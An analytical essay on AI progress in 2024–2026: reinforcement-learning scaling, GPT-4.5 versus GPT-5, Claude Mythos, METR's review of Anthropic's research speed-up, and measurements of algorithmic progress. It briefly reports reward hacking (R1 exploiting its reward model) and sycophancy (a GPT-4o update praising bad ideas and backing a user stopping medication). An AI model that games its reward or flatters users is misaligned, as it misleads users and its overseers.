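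There is a plausible way for that to work. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would need about ten billion attempts to solve the problem once, so it can't learn from that problem directly. If it first learns the individual steps on easier problems and reaches 90% on each, it will solve the hard problem about 35% of the time. It seems odd to say that the solution was already in the base model when nobody could have got it out. This doesn't undermine Yue and colleagues' experiments, in which the base models found solutions within about a thousand attempts, but their result may not hold for longer training on a well-chosen series of problems.

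The objection matters less to users than to researchers. Someone who asks a maths question wants one answer and usually can't pick the right one out of 256. If training makes the right answer the one a chatbot is likely to give first, the chatbot has become much more useful, just as InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3. The objection matters more for predicting the next leap, because if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its gains will run out unless the base model improves too.

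Training on a better model's solutions avoids this limit. When Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had trained on R1's written solutions, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning this way, using worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, yet the model did impressively well on benchmarks. So other companies can catch up with very little compute, but only after one company has made a reasoning model.

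### A new thing to scale

OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. That gave companies two new ways to use compute. Only a few months later, OpenAI announced o3, which it trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1.

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance grows with this kind of training, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

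R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe, so a small test can favour the recipe with the lower ceiling. The table compares two invented recipes that both start at 30%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 200 hours of chip time. The second has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1,000 hours.

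| Hours of chip time | Fast recipe, ceiling 50% | Slow recipe, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

A team that stopped at 1,000 hours would choose the fast recipe and not find out what it had missed. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real recipes.

They also found that small details can matter a great deal. One program writes the solutions and another updates the parameters, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many popular tricks, by contrast, changed how quickly a model reached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, combines only existing methods, which they had tested one by one.

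To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. That is a modest extrapolation compared with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in maths were reliable up to about twice the compute already spent, and less reliable for coding and planning. It also notes that most training runs never get near the ceiling. In that range, a simpler rule works about as well, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

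### When its share of the compute can't grow quickly

Early reinforcement learning took little compute because companies did so little of it. The next table shows what happens as it grows, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
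| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs almost nothing at the top of the table and a very large amount at the bottom. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens, so 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as 100 times as much inference. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as its pretraining. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this kind of scaling became too expensive.

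Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion earlier that year. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of all training compute, it can't grow faster than the total, which was rising about fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with the four months it took from o1 to o3.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* looks for the effect in a broader measure, the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete half the time. METR, a research organisation, estimates this length by how long the tasks take people. The length had been doubling about every seven months, but from 2024 it doubled about every three and a half. The post attributes the speed-up largely to reinforcement learning, which would mean the improvement needed little extra compute, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave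 models with about ten times the task length expected from the old trend. On this view, reinforcement learning produced a one-time step-change worth about two years' progress at the old pace, but the gain was spread over many releases.

Ord's figures may not hold generally. He read the slopes off OpenAI's published charts, mostly for a single maths exam, and other companies don't publish such data. He also attributes the improvement from o1 to o3 to ten times more reinforcement learning, though o3 may have had a better base model. Most importantly, his slopes describe the methods of 2024 and 2025. A better method can raise scores without more compute, as the fix to the arithmetic did.

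The other limit is the supply of checkable problems. For essays, advice and much of what people ask chatbots, no program can tell whether an answer is right. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps the model learned to exploit the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, says these rewards were workable only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Further progress on tasks that can't be checked depends on finding a reward the model can't exploit, which requires a better method, not more chips.

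### Why few people noticed o1

OpenAI added o1-preview to ChatGPT the day it announced the model, but the release didn't cause the kind of excitement that ChatGPT had in late 2022. According to Sam Altman, only a small minority of ChatGPT's users chose a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu and then wait while it worked. Many had little reason to do so, because they were asking for the kinds of writing on which raters hadn't preferred o1-preview.

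DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, within days of R1's release, although R1 was no great advance on OpenAI's o1. The app was free, and it came from a little-known Chinese company that had nearly matched OpenAI on a reported budget far smaller than its rivals'. It also showed the model's full reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a summary. Many people were probably watching a model reason for the first time, though paying ChatGPT subscribers had had access to one for four months. Download counts don't measure how many people used R1, because the app offered it as an option alongside a model that answered straight away.

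## 2025–2026: what larger models and better training each delivered

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with far more pretraining than earlier models. GPT-5, released in August, had far more post-training, including the kind of reasoning training behind o1. According to Epoch AI (2025), GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It was still the better chatbot, so improvement does not always require more scale.

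### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said that each 0.5 increase in GPT version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to pretrain GPT-4.5. By Kaplan's formula, a tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 11%. Sam Altman warned users not to expect record benchmark scores from GPT-4.5.

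The table gives OpenAI's own scores and launch prices, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs in open-source software.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 74.9% |
| Price per million tokens read | $2.50 | $75 | $1.25 |
| Price per million tokens written | $10 | $150 | $10 |

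(OpenAI gave GPT-4o a slightly lower GPQA score, 50.6%, when it launched o1.)

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o. It scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME maths exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for o1. Its biggest strength was knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 62.5%, while GPT-4o scored about 38%. GPT-5 scored only about 55% without web search, even in reasoning mode. Writing out the steps can help a model solve a maths problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a date of birth.

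Most people hardly noticed the improvement. In OpenAI's tests, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on about 57% of everyday questions and 63% of professional ones. Under the reward model's formula, those rates correspond to score leads of 0.28 and 0.54, while GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 0.86. Karpathy asked his followers on X to compare unlabeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and most voters preferred GPT-4 on four of the five questions. The poll was tiny and informal, but a tenfold increase in compute should have made a more noticeable difference.

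GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's and 15 times as much for its output, and within two months announced that it would remove the model from its API. GPT-5 would have to generate 15 times as many tokens as GPT-4.5, counting its reasoning tokens, before its output cost the same.

The model with better training beat the one with more pretraining on exams, programming and price, but the two releases differed in too many ways to show that method matters more than scale. OpenAI has disclosed neither model's size, and it had six more months to improve its data and pretraining methods before GPT-5. Some of the difference probably came from that work, because GPT-5 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified even without its reasoning mode.

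The experiment also lacks its most informative case, a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training. Such a model might have beaten GPT-5, but at a price few customers would pay. If so, GPT-5 shows that post-training was the cheaper way to improve in 2025, which could change once companies had used up its cheap gains. Epoch AI expected that to happen quickly, and wrote in the title of its article on GPT-5's training compute that GPT-6 probably wouldn't use less compute than GPT-4.5.

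### Liking a chatbot and getting more from it

GPT-5's reception was mixed, although Epoch AI found that it was a major leap over GPT-4 on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between. o3 had already scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, so for subscribers used to o3, GPT-5 was an improvement of less than 6 percentage points on that benchmark.

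Someone who had only used GPT-4o had much more to gain. Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7% after GPT-5 launched, and the share of paying subscribers from 7% to 24%. GPT-5 must have been the first reasoning model many of them had used. But the launch upset many people because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day.

Users complained that GPT-5 was cold and its answers too short, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers within days. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. GPT-5 was also partly a system for sending each question to a fast model or a reasoning model, and that system broke on the first day, so many users got worse answers than they should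 have.

The protests are weak evidence about capability. The people who posted were the ones who minded most, and they were often judging the chatbot's manner, which science or programming benchmarks don't measure. But some people use a chatbot partly for its friendly manner, and for them the replacement was a loss that a higher exam score didn't make up for.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o caused the chatbot to flatter users. It praised bad ideas, and one user posted a reply in which it supported their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

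According to OpenAI, the update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery, but its usual tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

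Blind preference votes are an unreliable way to detect a sudden improvement, because people usually choose between two answers before acting on either. InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 is still convincing, because GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked. But when both models do what was asked, a more pleasant answer can win without being more useful. A better test would check whether a program the model wrote still ran a week later, or whether people who followed its advice were glad they did.

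### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It didn't release Mythos to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

The jump is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, a dashboard of AI trends, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic charts its own version, which includes some internal tests, with Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos at about 161. At the earlier rate of nearly 16 points a year, those eight points would have taken six months.

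Anthropic also estimated how much faster its models were improving by fitting one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. When the second line began at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. When it began one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The slope of a line fitted to so few models is very uncertain. Even a one-month difference in release date can change it substantially, since a gain of eight points in two months is 48 points a year, but the same gain in three months is 32.

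In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations. He thought the two most likely were that Mythos was a fluke or a case of catching up, and that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute.

Some evidence supports the catching-up explanation. Epoch AI hadn't scored Mythos when Todd wrote, but an outside estimate, which converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, put the model roughly on the industry-wide trend. If Anthropic had been behind, that score could be a leap for the company without being unusual for the field. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the company's old trend.

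A larger model would also explain why Opus 4.7 didn't share the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Its training compute isn't public. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, speculated that it was around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on how much compute Anthropic seemed to have. Even if he's right, that figure is close to what the industry's long-run growth in training compute predicts for 2026, so it wouldn't show that Mythos was unusually large for its time.

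Todd's third explanation was that models were learning general skills for long tasks. An AI agent that can plan and correct its own mistakes over a week might need little more to work for a month. If so, progress on long tasks should keep speeding up. One reader replied that people don't work like that, because a junior programmer who can finish a major feature alone still can't lead a project with a million lines of code. METR's measurements of task length don't settle the matter, because Globaia's copy of the chart stops at about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

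The last explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd doubted this because the models they had been using weren't good enough. He thought Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity was realistic, and that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

In its documentation for the model, Anthropic agreed that AI wasn't the cause. It said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that interviews with the people involved confirmed AI hadn't helped them significantly. It also said it couldn't reveal the details of the advance. This is the closest thing in 2026 to a claim that a new method produced a sudden jump. Anthropic told some outside reviewers more, but the public doesn't know the method or the training compute, so it can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain. A new method may also have made a larger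 model worth training, in which case the improvement couldn't be neatly divided between method and scale even with that information.

### Inside Anthropic

METR got a much closer look later in the year, when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Long extracts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 employees.

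METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the index, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate uses more models than the April one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that these models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single step up and that progress then continued at its old pace. The public models alone, he says, are still consistent with that view.

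The result still depends on how the analysis is done, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been behind in 2025, so that part of its later growth was catching up, or that other companies' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

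Public scores for the whole industry show much less acceleration. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about 14 months earlier in June 2024. That is a gain of roughly 18 points a year. By November 2026, according to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record by another 24 points to 174 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. Released models lag behind companies' internal ones, so a recent speed-up may not have reached the public yet. But ordinary users have little reason so far to think that the pace of progress has doubled.

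METR's finding on compute is the most relevant to whether better methods can replace scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but compute could still have been contributing. If growth in training compute supplied half of the earlier 15 points a year and continued as before, it would still supply 7.5 points. Everything else must then have risen from 7.5 points to 21.5, nearly three times as much. Half is only an illustration, but whatever compute's true share, the other sources of progress must have more than doubled for the total to double.

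METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI's help with research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The role of other causes in late 2025 fits Anthropic's account of Mythos, since much of the work behind a model announced in April would have been done by then. Globaia reports that Anthropic measured Claude as leading 26% of the work of building its models in August, with a person approving the result, and that none of the work was fully automated.

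In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (2026), METR had also criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

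Even an accurate survey wouldn't give the speed of progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the gain in productivity to a power below 1:

speed-up = (productivity gain)^a

If progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power a, Todd's figures, in which 1.6 times the productivity gives 1.2 times the progress, imply that a is about 0.4. Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold productivity gain gives 1.75 times the progress implies nearly the same value. But when Anthropic assessed Mythos, it thought that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, which makes a about 0.19.

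| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up if a = 0.4 | Speed-up if a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 4.4 | 2.0 |

METR's figure of two lies between the two results for a twelvefold gain, which is mildly reassuring. But employees may have overestimated the gain, and *a* may be higher than either value. If both are true, the errors could cancel out.

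This kind of progress also needs a great deal of compute, though not for training. Globaia reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If AI agents find better algorithms by running thousands of experiments, a company with few chips can't easily do the same. The resulting method may still be an algorithmic advance, even if the search for it was expensive.

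Outsiders can't check the assessment, which is its most serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and might help other companies go faster.

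McCandlish's explanation suggests that there are methods worth hiding, but it doesn't show whether they amount to one large advance or a hundred small ones. METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because METR isn't paid by the companies it assesses and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR was also allowed to say that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what access to private material can add. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

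METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong in either direction, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

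Even if METR is right that the rate of improvement doubled, someone who used each new model as it came out would see ordinary improvements arriving more often, not a step change.

### Did usefulness follow the scores?

Programming is the best area to examine, because coding agents improved greatly in this period and companies pay for them. A coding agent is a model that can read and edit a project's files, run the program and try again when something fails. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in Globaia's chart rose from 31% to 83%.

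Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

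Total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises, so faster growth may not mean that customers found each new generation of models more useful than the last. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined growth rate rises each year because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

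| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1 times |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6 times |

The total grows faster each year only because the faster company makes up more of it. But Anthropic did speed up in early 2026. Todd gives an annualised growth rate of 81 times for the first three months, meaning revenue tripled in one quarter. He doubted that this could last, since there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers. The price of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months, as one would expect if people had suddenly found more uses for them.

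Sales show that customers expected the agents to be worth the money, and continued sales suggest that they often were. Sales don't show how much more software people produced. METR's 2025 trial is better designed for that question, because METR chose at random which tasks programmers could use AI for. But it tested tools from early 2025 on experts working in projects they knew well, who are the people an agent is least likely to help, so it's a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

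A passing score also doesn't always mean the work is finished. In March 2026 METR published a note titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it into the official version. The benchmark counts a bug as fixed if the tests pass, but a project's maintainers also want readable code that fits with the rest. If a programmer has to rewrite the change, the agent has saved less time than its score suggests.

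Outside programming, use has grown more slowly than ability. Globaia cites four tests from Stanford's AI Index 2026 that measure how well agents do tasks such as browsing websites and operating a computer. The best models scored between 1% and 20% on these tests in 2024, and now score between 66% and 93%. Yet in most business functions, fewer than 10% of companies have deployed agents. Companies may need time to change how they work. Someone also has to check every task done by an agent that fails one in five, and in many jobs checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

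## 2024–2026: measuring how much progress comes from algorithms

METR has seen Anthropic's own figures on algorithmic efficiency, but they aren't public. Other outside researchers estimate what better algorithms contribute by comparing published models or training small ones. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from about 9% to a factor of 60, partly because they measure different things.

### A trend fitted to 231 models

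Ho and colleagues collected test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to use 231 of them. If two models have the same size and the same amount of training text, but the newer one predicts Wikipedia better, its developers must have done something else right. To measure this, the researchers took Chinchilla's formula for the loss and replaced the real number of parameters, N, and tokens, D, with effective amounts that grow every year:

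N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add together. If better methods halve the parameters needed every 24 months and the text needed every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

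The real data gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which makes training about 2.7 times as efficient each year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and cites a 2024 study. That study is probably this one, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that increase (6 of 10.3 factors of ten), and better methods account for the rest.

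Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally. Nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and they don't claim that a tiny model built with every modern method could match a large one.

### How the credit was split

Besides counting tenfold steps, Ho and colleagues divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a result that several players produced together. Dividing the credit is difficult because the value of a better method depends on whether the extra compute has already been added.

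Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 50, a better method alone would lower it to 80, and both together would lower it to 35. If we add the compute first, we credit it with 50 points of the drop and the method with 15. If we add the method first, we credit it with 20 points and the compute with 45. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 47.5 points for compute and 17.5 for the method, or 73% and 27% of the total drop.

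The actual calculation has four factors: more parameters, more text, better use of parameters, and better use of text. The table combines the last two as "better methods".

| Step | More parameters | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
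| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

Over all the pairs of models they compared, 60–95% of the improvement came from more compute and data, and 5–40% from better methods.

The second row looks odd because replacing the LSTM with the Transformer was the biggest change of method in the period. The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate every year, so it counts the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer as two years of average progress, regardless of what researchers invented in that time. The split is therefore much better at showing how fast compute grew than how much any invention mattered.

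To estimate the Transformer's contribution, the researchers added a term that lets Transformers have a lower loss than other designs. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, or about two years of normal progress, but the confidence interval is 3.3 to 45.7 times.

Another problem is that developers tend to give the largest training runs to the methods they trust most. Compute and quality therefore rise together, and anyone fitting a trend can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill made this criticism in a 2025 note on selection bias. According to Gundlach and colleagues, he argued that correcting for it might lower the estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold. That would reduce 22,000 to roughly 2,000. Ho and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't cleanly separate the effects of compute and quality.

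### Adding up the inventions one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most changes improved compute efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and a few came close to 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Multiplying 7.9 by generous allowances for untested changes (2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers) gives about 76, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

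They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The loss fell along these curves, where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^−0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^−0.093

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of the Transformer's. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of about 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. The researchers estimate that it was about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

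By contrast, when the researchers reversed four improvements that came after 2017 at once, the curve had nearly the same slope, with an exponent of −0.089. Those changes help a small model about as much as a large one.

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a typical notable model that year. They added the gain they calculated from switching to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and training text.

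| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, counted in tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

So two advances account for 88% of the gain, and both help more in larger training runs. Without them, a decade of research would have cut the compute developers needed by less than two-thirds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's progress could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law.

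Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, and that growth alone raised the measured gain from the Transformer, even in years when nobody improved the architecture. If training runs had stopped growing in 2017, the yearly trend would show much less algorithmic progress since then.

### How far the small experiments reach

The figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these curves had 29 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on the curves staying straight over a 65,000-fold increase in compute. GPT-4's training is estimated to have used over a thousand times more compute than the top of that range.

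Small errors in the slope matter a lot over that distance. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the 22,000 from the fitted trend, so the agreement between the two methods isn't very impressive. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, twice the current figure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the older number. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale was 2.6 in both versions, or only about 9% a year.

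The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better training settings could narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so the gap might have been wider with longer passages.

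The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula for that rule, a model with Gopher's budget should have had about 800 billion parameters, but DeepMind gave Gopher 280 billion. The real gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule was therefore probably smaller than the formula suggests for a run of that size. Ho and colleagues calculated a twofold to fourfold gain at the scale of the largest models of their time.

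I would trust the direction of these results more than the numbers.<br>

### Do big advances need big computers to find them?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A researcher with few chips may never recognise the most valuable methods if their benefits appear only in large training runs.

Sanderson and colleagues had divided advances the same way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They classed the Transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the others) as dependent on compute. They classed three others as useful at any scale: a newer way of marking word order, a standard way of keeping the numbers inside a network stable, and FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on graphics chips.

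They tested some of these in two sizes of a small GPT-style model. The methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline as the model grew. This fits their theory, but the compute-dependent methods didn't clearly help at either size. For the big gains, they relied on other people's results, including a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, which they calculated from 2017 translation scores.

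Ryan Greenblatt replied that the three largest advances were first developed at tiny scale. The history supports him on the Transformer. Training the big translation model of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and one of the chips that trained Olmo 3 could now do that in about a day. The Transformer's advantage was also visible in small runs, where Gundlach and colleagues measured a nearly eightfold gain at the bottom of their range. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers often find compute-dependent methods in small experiments, and note that mixture of experts already showed promise in the smaller models of 2017.

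But we only know about the advances that somebody found. Researchers have probably abandoned some ideas that looked bad in small tests but would have been excellent at 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody can count those. Small experiments have clearly been enough to find some very large advances, though even with the Transformer, it took large runs to learn how big an advance it was.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping for a sudden improvement. A small team could find the next big method, and a company that already owns the chips could then apply it at full scale within one release. That would take a lot of compute, but no more than the company has today.

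### Better text

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that compute can't explain. Beren Millidge thinks the name is misleading because most of that improvement comes from better training data. The forum post *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which discusses his argument, predicts that developers will run out of new text between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

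Neither of the main studies can rule out that some of the progress came from better training data. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better data. They judged from other research that it was worth at most about a factor of 3.

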